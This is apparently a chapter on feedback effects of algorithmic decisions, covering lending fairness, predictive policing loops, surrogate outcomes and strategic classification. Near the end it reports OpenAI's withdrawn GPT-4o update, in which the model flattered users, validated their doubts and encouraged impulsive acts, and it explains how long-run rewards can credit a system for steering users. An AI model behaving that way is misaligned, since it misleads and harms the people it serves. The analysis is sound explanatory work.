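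Separating the forecast from the decision doesn't help when publishing the forecast is the action. Simon's voters react to the published number, so a pollster who chose it for its effect on turnout would no longer be forecasting, and voters who found out would have reason to stop believing it. Fybish and Susnjak report a similar concern from Khosrowi, who is satisfied neither with welcoming the effects of predictions nor with trying to cancel them out. Welcoming them can let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility, and cancelling them may give up real benefits. The lender is in an easier position than the pollster because it can charge the low rate and still report truthfully that one borrower in five will default.

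## Effects that accumulate over repeated decisions

If a navigation service goes back to its old forecasts, the old traffic returns. Lending decisions can have longer-lasting effects. For example, if a lender's high rates cause a borrower to default, the default stays on the borrower's file even after the lender cuts those rates.

To describe such effects, researchers give each person a *state*, which contains everything about her that affects what happens later, such as her savings, debts and credit history. If s is her state this year and a is the lender's action, her state next year is

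s′ = F(s, a, chance)

An action has a long-term effect if it changes the next state, s′, because later decisions then start from a different state. The change in traffic is only a one-step reaction, which depends on today's forecast and ends when the service replaces that forecast. A population's state is the number of people in each individual state, and small changes to it can add up. A lending rule that lowers a group's average credit score by 5 points a year will lower it by 50 points in ten years if nothing offsets the losses.

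### When a loan lowers a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how lending rules change credit scores over a single round of loans. In their simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. If p is the chance that an applicant repays, a loan changes her score on average by

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

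The loan raises her expected score only if p, the probability that she repays, is above two in three. At p = 0.6, she is more likely than not to repay, but the loan lowers her expected score by 15 points.

The lender has its own break-even point. In our example it is 75%, because the lender earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $3,000 on a default. Liu and colleagues considered lenders for whom a default costs four or ten times what a good loan earns, which puts the break-even point at 80% or about 91%. In all these cases the lender's break-even point is higher than the borrower's, so a lender that cares only about profit never makes a loan that it expects to lower the borrower's score, though it refuses some that would raise it. A lender that lost only $1,000 on a default would be more dangerous, because it would lend to anyone with p above 50%, including many people whose scores would probably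 fall.

Suppose 100 people in group A apply to the original lender. Ten have a 90% chance of repaying, ten have 80%, twenty have 70%, thirty have 60% and thirty have 40%. The lender approves the safest applicants first.

| Share of group A approved | Chance of repaying, last people added | Change in the group's mean score | Lender's profit from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | +5.25 | $6,000 |
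| 20% | 80% | +8.25 | $8,000 |
| 40% | 70% | +9.75 | $4,000 |
| 70% | 60% | +5.25 | −$14,000 |
| 90% | 40% | −6.75 | −$42,000 |

Plotting the third column against the first gives what Liu and colleagues call the *outcome curve*. It rises as long as each new loan goes to someone with more than a two-in-three chance of repaying, and then falls.

Left alone, the lender would approve 20% of group A. It would also approve 90% of a second group, B, which has 900 applicants, 810 with a 90% chance of repaying and 90 with a 40% chance. A regulator who wants to help group A might require the lender to approve the same share of each group, a rule called demographic parity. The lender can still choose the share, and 90% is the most profitable because refusing good borrowers in the larger group would cost more than lending to risky ones in the smaller group. Group A's mean score then falls by 6.75 points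 instead of rising by 8.25.

Equality of opportunity, which equalises approval rates among good applicants only, does no better here. The lender would approve about 93% of group A, and the group's mean score would fall by about 8 points. With other numbers, this rule can do much better than demographic parity, or make the lender approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without a rule. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise a group's mean score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on group sizes and score distributions. A moderate increase in lending would help in the example, since any approval rate between 20% and 50% would raise group A's mean score more than the profit-seeking lender's rate does.

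They also applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black and white non-Hispanic people as the two groups. When a default cost the lender four times what a good loan earned, lending to both groups at equal rates lowered the Black group's mean score, while profit maximisation and equality of opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times what a good loan earned, none of the three rules lowered it. A lender that cautious refuses many people who would benefit from a loan, so a rule that forces it to lend more can help more of them.

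The scores and repayment rates in that test are real, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the conclusion depends on them. If a default removed only 75 points, approving 90% of group A would raise its mean score by 18 points, compared with 10.5 under the profit-seeking rule. The model also leaves an applicant's score unchanged after a refusal, which is wrong for the delivery driver who falls behind on her bills because she can't repair her van. If the lender underestimates how likely group A is to repay, it lends the group too little to begin with, so rules that increase lending are more likely to help.

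Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct objective, maximising the improvement in the disadvantaged group's mean score while limiting the lender's loss of profit. In the table, the lender would approve 40% of group A at a cost of $4,000. This seems better than hoping that equal rates will have the right effect, but the lender has to know how loans change scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a classification algorithm that lets the user limit the chance, to 5% for example, that it returns a model with an unfair delayed impact. As the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, such methods estimate the delayed impact from data on what happened later, which means waiting for those data.

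### Patrols and police records

Effects can also accumulate in an institution's records while the people it deals with stay the same. Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they find there, and the new records go into the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls.

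Suppose a town has one police officer and two areas, A and B. The police keep an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every morning, they draw a ball at random and send the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the police put the ball back with another of the same colour. If not, they put back only the ball they drew.

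Suppose that crime is equally common in both areas, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The officer goes to area A on 60% of days, so on average 60% of the new records come from area A, and its share of the urn stays at 60% instead of moving towards the correct 50%. In the long run the share settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so the officer could end up spending 95% of days in one area even though both have the same amount of crime. If it starts with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in two regions of Oakland, California, the first region's share would almost certainly stay close to 62%, even after years of extra data.

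Ensign and colleagues prove that if one area has even slightly more crime than the other, the police eventually send the officer there all the time. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. When area A has half the balls, it supplies 47.6% of the new records, which is also the share of patrols it would get if patrols matched crime. But then its share of the urn falls below half, so the officer visits less often and it supplies an even smaller share of the records. By the time it has 10% of the balls, it supplies 9.2% of the new records.

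They simulated the same process for the two Oakland regions, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have spent 56.7% of their time in the first region, but in the urn model that share moved towards 100%. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they are recorded regardless of where the police are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the first region a long-run share of about 60%, which is much closer to 56.7% but still too high.

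The correction is to throw away more of the records from places that the police visit more. If the officer spends 90% of days in area A, the police keep only 10% of the crimes discovered there and 90% of those discovered in area B. When crime is equally common, each area then adds the same number of balls on average:

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9

When crime rates differ between areas, new balls arrive in proportion to those rates. The police could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, as the lender in the section on labels counted each approved applicant of a kind it rarely approved several times. Reports from residents don't need this adjustment.

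Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on PredPol, a commercial system used in Los Angeles, by filtering the records before the software received them. In simulations of a year of policing, its forecasts were still noisy but varied around the correct ratio. The method relies on officers discovering crime, and residents reporting it, at rates that match the true ones. If people in one area distrust the police and report less, the corrected system can still learn the wrong rates. The analysis also assumes that crime rates stay fixed, so it doesn't cover what heavy policing might do to an area's residents over the years.

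### Choosing for more than one step

A loan that loses money this year can still be worth making if it improves the borrower's state. Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying. The expected loss on her loan is $200, so the lender refuses. But suppose that if she repays, her chance of repaying a second loan next year is 90%, which makes that loan worth $600, and that if she defaults, the lender won't lend to her again. If the lender values next year's money at 90% of this year's, offering the first loan is worth

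−200 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 600 = $178

A lender that looks two years ahead would therefore approve her.

The general version of this calculation is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each step. The aim is to find the decision rule with the highest expected total

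r₁ + ζr₂ + ζ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward in the first period and ζ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the loan example, the lender goes back to refusing if ζ is below about 0.48. Reinforcement learning, the alternative that Lipton looked to, searches for such rules.

The reward could be something other than profit, such as the borrower's wealth or health, but a distant reward is hard to learn from. If a borrower is better off in ten years, the lender has to work out which of many decisions contributed, and how much was due to a new job or a growing economy. Liu and colleagues studied only a single round of lending, partly because economic conditions may matter more than lending decisions over longer periods. Rewarding long-term outcomes can also give a system an incentive to manipulate people, which a later section discusses.

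Pursuing a long-term goal may also mean treating people worse now. In simulations from *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), rules optimised for the long run eventually gave two groups similar chances of a loan, but the chances differed greatly for the first 20 steps. An applicant refused during those steps may not benefit from the later equality.

Testing decision rules on real people is often unacceptable. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, point out that a lender would have to use rules it expects to fail in order to measure long-term harm to a protected group, which would be unethical and conflict with fair-lending regulations. Existing loan files are little help because they usually come from a single approval rule and don't follow people through repeated decisions. Researchers therefore use simulations.

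### Simulated borrowers

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a set of tools that Google released for such simulations. One experiment extended the lending model of Liu and colleagues to many rounds and found that a lender can satisfy equality of opportunity every year but violate it over the whole period. For example, say the lender approves 40% of creditworthy applicants in each group in a bad year and 80% in a good one. If group A has 100 creditworthy applicants in the bad year and 300 in the good one, the lender approves 280 of the 400 over both years, or 70%. If group B has 300 in the bad year and 100 in the good one, the lender approves 200 of the 400, or 50%.

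Palit and colleagues built a more detailed simulator with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on a public dataset of adults' incomes. In the simulator, people who repay a loan become wealthier. Groups with more wealth and more past approvals apply more often, so a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stops applying. The table shows the results for a lender that learned to take this response into account.

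| What the lender maximises | Final wealth gap between men and women | Profit, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1,181 | 7.5 |
| Profit, with a penalty if approval rates for good applicants differ | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Profit, with a penalty if average wealth differs | 47 | 4.9 |

The first penalty made little difference because the lender soon equalised its approval rates and had nothing more to correct. But men started out wealthier, so they applied about four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women receiving a loan in each period peaked early and then fell to 1.8%. The penalty on the wealth gap remained effective because the gap tended to reopen.

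Palit and colleagues recommend that lenders equalise outcomes instead of decisions, but this recommendation relies on a simulator in which a default costs the lender money and leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. Lending more to women can therefore close the gap without making any woman poorer, whereas in the model of Liu and colleagues the same loans could lower women's scores. Results for a lender that seeks only profit also depend on the simulator. Palit and colleagues report that such a lender did no long-term harm to the disadvantaged group in the earlier Google simulations, but in theirs it was as harmful as one constrained by equality of opportunity. They present their simulator as a way to compare methods, which is a fair description of what it can support.

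*FairSense* (2025), another simulation tool, takes its assumptions about lending, opioid risk scores and policing from published studies, but its results are only as valid as those assumptions. Simulations are better at showing that something can happen than that it will. In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance alone can produce a temporary gap between two equal groups, and a very small advantage from network effects can make the gap permanent. A lender that reaches parity once would therefore have to keep checking for it.

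### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

When an institution can run an experiment but can't wait for the final result, it may be able to use early results. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one. The *surrogate index* is the average long-term outcome among people with given short-term outcomes:

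index(S) = E(Y given S)

Here S is the list of short-term outcomes and Y is the long-term outcome. An analyst estimates the index from older data that contain both, then measures how much a new programme changes the index.

Suppose a city wants to know whether job training will raise employment after nine years. In its old records, 70% of the people who had a job after 18 months also had one after nine years, compared with 40% of the others. A new trial finds that training raises the share with a job after 18 months from 50% to 60%. The estimated effect on employment after nine years is therefore 0.1 × (70 − 40) = 3 percentage points.

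This is correct only if the training affects the long-term outcome entirely through the short-term ones. Formally, Y must be independent of the treatment given S. The estimate is too high if the course places people in temporary jobs that soon end, and too low if it teaches skills that help only after several years. The link between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the old data and the new trial. Using several short-term outcomes, such as earnings as well as employment, makes the first condition more plausible because they can capture more of the ways a programme works.

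Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California whose nine-year results were already known. They found that employment rates from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's long-term effect on average employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the long-term data. A training course is a relatively easy case because it ends. Earlier methods mostly dealt with the lasting effects of short treatments, so *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* develops a version for treatments that continue. A change to a recommender system that people use every day would be such a treatment. The review *Fair ranking* (2022) notes that tests of recommenders on stored data don't always predict the results of long-term simulations or live experiments.

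### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

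OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning, but each score covers a single response, so it leaves out later effects on the user much as a supervised loss does. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that the ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that in some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

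Before release, the update's results on stored test questions looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results from users.

A thumbs-up is a kind of surrogate, but it doesn't meet the condition that Athey and colleagues set. Ratings can be a good sign of whether an answer helped, but once the model trains on them, it can earn higher ratings by agreeing with people, without helping them any more.

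The episode is weaker evidence about slow, accumulating effects. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, and its two accounts don't measure whether the update had any lasting effect on users. A direct test for flattery might have caught the problem without a long-term study, and OpenAI said it would add such tests. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would take longer to measure and could still miss some harms, since someone who quits a job on a chatbot's bad advice might remain satisfied with the chatbot.

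## How people respond to the rule that judges them

In the lending models of the last section, a loan changes an applicant's credit score after the lender decides. Applicants can also change what the lender sees before then. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study which phone users a digital lender approved. After several months, the fraudster had worked out the algorithm and took $30,000 in a single day.

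Most people respond in smaller ways. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for bigger loans was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in mobile accounts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, cites an Indonesian study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a later survey, people under-reported owning one by 16% to look poorer.

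### A published cutoff

*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules for people who adapt to them. Podimata (2025) surveys the field in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* and traces it to a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, who described the problem as a game:

1. The deployer publishes a decision rule, f.
2. Each person starts with features x and picks the new features x′ that maximise value(f(x′)) − cost(x, x′), which is what the decision is worth to them minus what the change costs them.
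3. The deployer applies the rule to x′.

The deployer wants the rule with the lowest expected loss after people have adapted:

E(loss(f(x′), y))

Ordinary supervised learning minimises the same expression with x in place of x′. Since x′ depends on f, changing the rule changes the data, as in performative prediction. But strategic classification derives the distribution map from what people want and how hard it is for them to change x.

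Suppose 100 people apply to the lender, one with each whole-number score from 0 to 99. Those with 50 or more are qualified, meaning they would repay. Each applicant gains 10 units of benefit from being accepted and gives up 1 unit for every point they add to their score. If the cutoff is 50, everyone who starts at 40 or above reaches it, assuming that the person at 40, who just breaks even, chooses to do so. The ten people who started between 40 and 49 get loans without having become any more likely to repay.

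The lender can respond by raising the cutoff to 60. Someone at 49 would then need 11 more points, which would cost more than acceptance is worth. Only people who start at 50 or above would reach the cutoff, so the lender would again make no mistakes.

The right cutoff is easy to find here because there is one feature and everybody faces the same costs. With many features, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for *separable* costs, where each set of features is assigned a number and the cost of a change is the new number minus the old one. They also showed that finding a near-optimal rule is computationally intractable for general costs.

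### Who pays for the higher cutoff

A qualified person at 50 used to get a loan without spending anything. Now she has to spend 10, which is as much as the loan is worth to her. Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018) named this kind of cost *social burden* in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. Social burden is the lowest cost at which a qualified person could get accepted, averaged over all qualified people.

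| Cutoff | Unqualified people accepted | Total cost to the 50 qualified people | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 5 | 15 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 0 | 55 | 1.1 |

Milli and colleagues prove that when an institution makes its rule stricter to counter strategic behaviour, any gain for the institution comes with a higher social burden. In the example, applicants spend 55 in total whether the cutoff is 50 or 60, but the stricter cutoff shifts the spending from unqualified people, who get loans they wouldn't otherwise get, to qualified people, who would otherwise lose theirs. Whether the stricter rule is justified depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does. A burden of 1.1 seems acceptable if it keeps incompetent surgeons out of hospitals, but a lender that only wants slightly higher profits has a weaker case.

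The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose a second group of 100 applicants has the same scores and the same chances of repaying, but each added point costs them 2, perhaps because they have less time or money to spare. They can raise their scores by only five points. At a cutoff of 60, the lender turns away the members of this group who started between 50 and 54, all of whom are qualified.

If the lender has to use one cutoff for both groups, it makes at least five mistakes, and it makes exactly five at any cutoff from 55 to 60. Every mistake is either accepting an unqualified person from the first group or rejecting a qualified person from the second. Podimata reports that Hu and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in their model.

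Hu and colleagues also found that subsidising the disadvantaged group can backfire. Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 55, and a charity then pays half of the second group's costs. Those applicants can now afford ten points, like everyone else, so the lender raises the cutoff to 60 and stops making mistakes. An applicant in the second group who starts at 52 used to pay 6 to gain three points, and now pays 8 to gain eight points. No applicant in either group is better off, and many are worse off.

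Some fairness rules have a similar weakness. A lender can equalise approval rates by rejecting more people from the advantaged group, but those people may be able to adapt and gain approval. In experiments on benchmark datasets, Estornell and colleagues (2023) found that after people adapt, such a rule can be less fair than one built only for accuracy. They showed that this doesn't happen if the rule equalises rates by approving more people from the disadvantaged group.

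### Gaming and improvement

In the cases so far, people raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. This is *gaming*, which changes only the measured features, whereas *improvement* changes the outcome that the deployer wants to predict. A student who switches schools to get a better class ranking is gaming, while one who studies harder is improving. A job applicant who suspects that software screens CVs can copy the advertisement's wording into hers or learn the skill it lists, and the software may give her the same score either way.

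The best rule depends on which of these responses people choose. If the ten applicants between 40 and 49 raised their scores by paying off debts, and this made them as reliable as anyone else at 50, the lender would make no mistakes with the original cutoff and would gain ten good borrowers. Raising the cutoff to 60 would only turn them away.

Even pure gaming can help a deployer if qualified people find it easier than unqualified people do. Suppose raising a score by one point takes a qualified applicant 1 unit of effort and an unqualified applicant 5. Unqualified applicants will then find it worthwhile to gain at most two points, so a cutoff of 52 keeps them all out, and the qualified applicants spend 3 units in total instead of 55. Economists would call this effort a signal. If unqualified people find gaming easier, as an experienced fraudster might, the effect is the opposite.

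Kleinberg and Raghavan studied which kinds of effort a rule can encourage. For example, a teacher might grade pupils on homework and a test, and a pupil might have one hour to spend. Studying for the hour adds 2 points to each mark. Cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark only, and copying homework adds 3 points to the homework mark only. If only the test counts, cheating on it is the best use of the hour. If the teacher adds the two marks together, studying is the best use, because it adds 4 points to the total and either form of cheating adds 3.

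Now suppose studying adds only 1 point to each mark. A pupil who spends half the hour on each form of cheating gains 1.5 points on both marks. The teacher sees only the marks, and both are higher than if she had studied, so no sensible way of combining them can make studying her best choice.

*Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* summarises research that established exactly when a rule can induce a given kind of effort. If some "reasonable" rule can do it (roughly, one that never penalises better marks), then so can a linear rule, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. A teacher who finds that no weights work can therefore stop looking for a cleverer formula and measure something else, for example with an oral exam.

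### Why encouraging improvement takes causal knowledge

The teacher in this example knew what each activity did, but a lender often doesn't know what effect a borrower's behavior has. Suppose its records show that borrowers with savings accounts default less. Savings may help people keep up their payments after a bad month, or careful people may tend both to save and to repay, in which case the account itself makes no difference.

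In 2020 Miller, Milli and Hardt argued that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a problem of this kind. Applied to the lender, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A change counts as improvement only if making it changes the outcome. Opening a savings account is improvement only if it makes the applicant more likely to repay.
2. Whether it does so is a question of cause and effect, because it concerns what would happen if the same person acted differently.
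3. A rule encourages improvement only if the changes that it makes worthwhile are improvements. Giving points for savings accounts encourages improvement if the accounts help people repay, and gaming if they don't.
4. Anyone with a reliable method for designing such rules could therefore use it to discover causes. If the method says that rewarding savings accounts will encourage improvement, then accounts must affect repayment.
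5. Records of features and outcomes usually can't settle what causes what, because different causal explanations can fit the same records.

Therefore, no method can reliably design these rules from such records alone. A lender might still design a good rule by luck, or because it already knows enough about what helps borrowers repay. For example, it can know without a study that paying off debts leaves a borrower with more money for the next instalment.

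The fifth premise also leaves open the option of running experiments. The lender could give a random half of applicants extra points for having a savings account and see whether more of them open accounts and fewer default. It would have to account for how the extra points also change whom it approves. Podimata describes work by Shavit and colleagues (2020) and Bechavod and colleagues (2021) on linear models, in which a deployer learns what affects the outcome by changing its rule and watching how people respond. So people who adapt to a rule can provide the causal information that the original records lacked. I think this makes the argument less discouraging than it first sounds, though testing rules on real applicants has the ethical problems described earlier.

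A lender that knows what causes repayment still has to choose a goal. Shavit and colleagues separate three: improving people's outcomes, predicting outcomes accurately after people adapt, and measuring what causes what. These goals can require different rules. If careful people open savings accounts and careless people don't, the account is a useful predictor even if it helps nobody repay. A lender that dropped every such feature would stop rewarding gaming but would also turn away more good borrowers.

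### A field experiment in Kenya

In an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Björkegren and colleagues tested a rule that anticipates gaming. About 27% of Kenyan adults then had a loan from a digital lender, and such lenders score applicants partly by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app instead paid participants based on what their phone use predicted about characteristics such as income or intelligence.

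The researchers first needed to know how people use their phones without any incentive, so in some weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour. In other weeks, the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. The number of texts they sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours.

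To use these measurements, the researchers assumed that small changes are cheap and larger ones increasingly expensive. If x₀ is a person's usual number of texts, β the payment per text and c a number that sets how fast the cost rises, the person picks the x that maximises

βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

The best choice is x = x₀ + β/c. Under the ordinary model for income, trained on the weeks without incentives, a person lost 0.395 cents per text and earned 0.625 cents per call. Given the estimated costs, a typical person would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts and making 1.3 more calls a week.

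If everybody sent 11 fewer texts, the researchers could correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every payment. But people differ in how easily they can adapt. A person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as one at the 10th, so once the rule is in use, a low number of texts can be a sign of either a high income or a talent for gaming. The robust rule therefore minimises the average of

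(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²

where α is a constant payment and y is the payment that the person's true characteristic calls for. The average also covers the estimated spread in c. For income, this cut the deduction per text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents and left the payment per call almost unchanged, at 0.542 cents.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that the user was, say, a high earner. It randomly assigned people to the ordinary or the robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. One disclosed rule, from the online appendix to Björkegren and colleagues (2026), paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Users could also move sliders to see what they would earn.

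The table shows the typical error in the payments across all the characteristics (the root mean squared error).

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it raised the error by only 9.3%. When both rules were disclosed, the robust one was 11% more accurate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

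The experiment is good evidence that a deployer can measure people's ability to game a rule and use the results to build a better one, but weaker evidence about how much a real lender would gain. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The model also overestimated the damage from gaming, predicting an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so the experiment didn't test whether a rule can encourage improvement.

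### Keeping the rule secret

Many deployers rely on secrecy instead. If the lender in the first example could keep its cutoff of 50 secret, nobody would know how to game it, and the lender would make no mistakes and impose no social burden. The Kenyan results offer some evidence that secrecy reduces gaming. When the app disclosed its rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 39% when it kept them secret. People who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, though these changes could be due to chance.

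But rules don't always stay secret, as the lender with the SIM-card fraudster discovered. Shavit and Moses (2019, *Extracting Incentives From Black-Box Decisions*) point out that people can also learn a rule by comparing many applicants with the decisions they received. If some applicants learn that the cutoff is 50, and the lender secretly raises it to 60 to stop them, it will reject qualified people who score between 50 and 59 and didn't know they needed more points.

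Deployers often retrain their models to keep up with gaming, but this can fail for the reasons given in the section on performative prediction. Björkegren and colleagues ran a simulation whose numbers they chose to show how bad things can get. An ordinary model had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, the next retraining brought it back to about 4,200, and it kept alternating between the two. The robust rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did about as well as the robust rule after four rounds, then got somewhat worse.

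Secrecy also harms the people the deployer judges, because they don't know which changes count and can waste effort on the wrong ones. Shavit and Moses adapt an example from Eubanks about families in distress, who are more likely both to use food aid and to default on debts. A credit model could learn to count food aid against them, so parents might go without it for fear of losing access to loans. If the lender doesn't say what its model uses, parents may avoid aid even when the model ignores it.

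Some people also learn more about the rule than others. Podimata describes a model by Bechavod and colleagues (2022) in which applicants learn about a rule from the experiences of people in their own group. Differences in what groups know, and in how hard it is for them to change, can leave some groups worse off even if the deployer designs the rule to maximise everyone's welfare.

US law already limits secrecy in credit scoring by requiring lenders' notices to list up to four key factors that lowered an applicant's score. But people may not be able to work out what to do from a list of factors. Shavit and Moses show that with a non-linear model, the best first step can depend on how many steps a person can take. Suppose that closing a credit card would raise a score by 5 points at once, while taking out a loan to combine several debts would lower it by 10 now and raise it by 40 after a year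 of payments. Somebody applying for a mortgage next month should close the card, but somebody applying in two years should take the loan, even though it lowers the score at first.

A deployer can publish partial information about its rule. Cohen and colleagues (2024), also in Podimata's survey, show how to release just enough for qualified people to pass without helping unqualified people game the rule. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that full secrecy can raise or lower a deployer's error. It can raise error because the deployer can better predict how people will respond to a published rule. The case for secrecy is strongest for features that people can change only by gaming. Hiding a rule that rewards real improvement, such as paying off debts, removes a reason to improve.

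### When people don't respond as the models assume

The basic game assumes that everyone knows the rule, knows how much effort or money each change would take, and makes the best choice. Real applicants often know little about how a lender scores them. The researchers in Nairobi rounded the numbers in their rules because people in focus groups struggled with decimals.

Defending against gaming that doesn't happen can do more harm than not defending at all. If only one in five of the 100 applicants in the earlier example adapts, a cutoff of 50 lets in two unqualified people on average. A cutoff of 60 keeps them out but rejects eight qualified people who didn't raise their scores. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) makes this criticism more generally. It shows that the standard model's stable solutions depend on everyone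 being perfectly strategic, and that its optimal rules can impose extreme burdens on people under other plausible assumptions about behaviour. It cites the noisy responses in Kenya as evidence that such assumptions are needed.

In response, researchers have weakened the assumptions. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which people respond as if each had a slightly wrong idea of the rule. Chen and colleagues (2020) assume only that nobody can move their features more than a certain distance, whatever their reasons. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) let the deployer be unsure how hard it is for people to change their features and look for the rule that does best in the worst case. These models are more realistic, but preparing for the worst case can require a higher cutoff, which again burdens qualified people.

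The Kenyan experiment suggests a more practical reply. People's responses were noisy, and the model was wrong about how much damage they would do, but the robust rule still did better than the ordinary one. Much of its advantage came from allowing for differences between people that the basic game leaves out. A deployer that measures responses doesn't need to assume everyone is rational, though measuring them is expensive. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but in simulations a rule based on them still did much better than the ordinary rule at predicting income, and about the same at predicting intelligence.

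The shortage of field tests is harder to answer. Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had put such a rule into use and tested it against real manipulation. Plenty of evidence shows that people adapt to rules, from school exams in New York to pollution monitoring in China, but very little shows whether the proposed rules would work better in those settings. Podimata, who has contributed to the theory, says that the field still needs to find a concrete application where its methods can be used and compared with others. She suggests recommender systems and health insurance. For a recommender, researchers would first have to find out whether users choose what to click with the algorithm in mind, what they are trying to get from it and how well they understand it.

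## Whether training rewards steering people

A system that predicts what people will click on can become more accurate by learning what they like or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. The lender in the section on performative prediction could also learn or steer, and a forecast of 0% or 100% default would have given it a lower error than the forecast it reached by retraining. Whether a system would find such a forecast depends on how its training assigns credit for accurate predictions.

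### Three kinds of credit

When the lender forecast 20%, 32% of its borrowers defaulted, so ordinary training raised the forecast to 32%. A forecast of 10% would have had a lower error in use than the 20% forecast (0.218 instead of 0.232) because fewer people would have defaulted. But the records don't contain those additional repayments. Training on fixed data neither rewards nor penalizes a forecast for its influence on outcomes.

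The lender could instead try several forecasts and keep the one that works best. Suppose three branches use different forecasts for a year.

| Branch's forecast | Default rate that follows | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.218 |

If head office copies the most accurate branch, the whole company will forecast 90%, and about three in four borrowers will default. Nobody has to intend this, or even to know that forecasts affect defaults, because each branch's error already includes the effect of its own forecast.

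A long-run reward directly credits a system for influencing people. Suppose a news app has 100 users and shows them one topic for two weeks. Sport gets 50 clicks each week. Celebrity gossip gets 40 clicks in the first week and 70 in the second, because seeing it gives people a taste for it. A system that maximises the first week's clicks shows sport. One that maximises the two-week total shows gossip, which gets 110 clicks instead of 100 because it changes what people like.

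### Tests with hidden incentives

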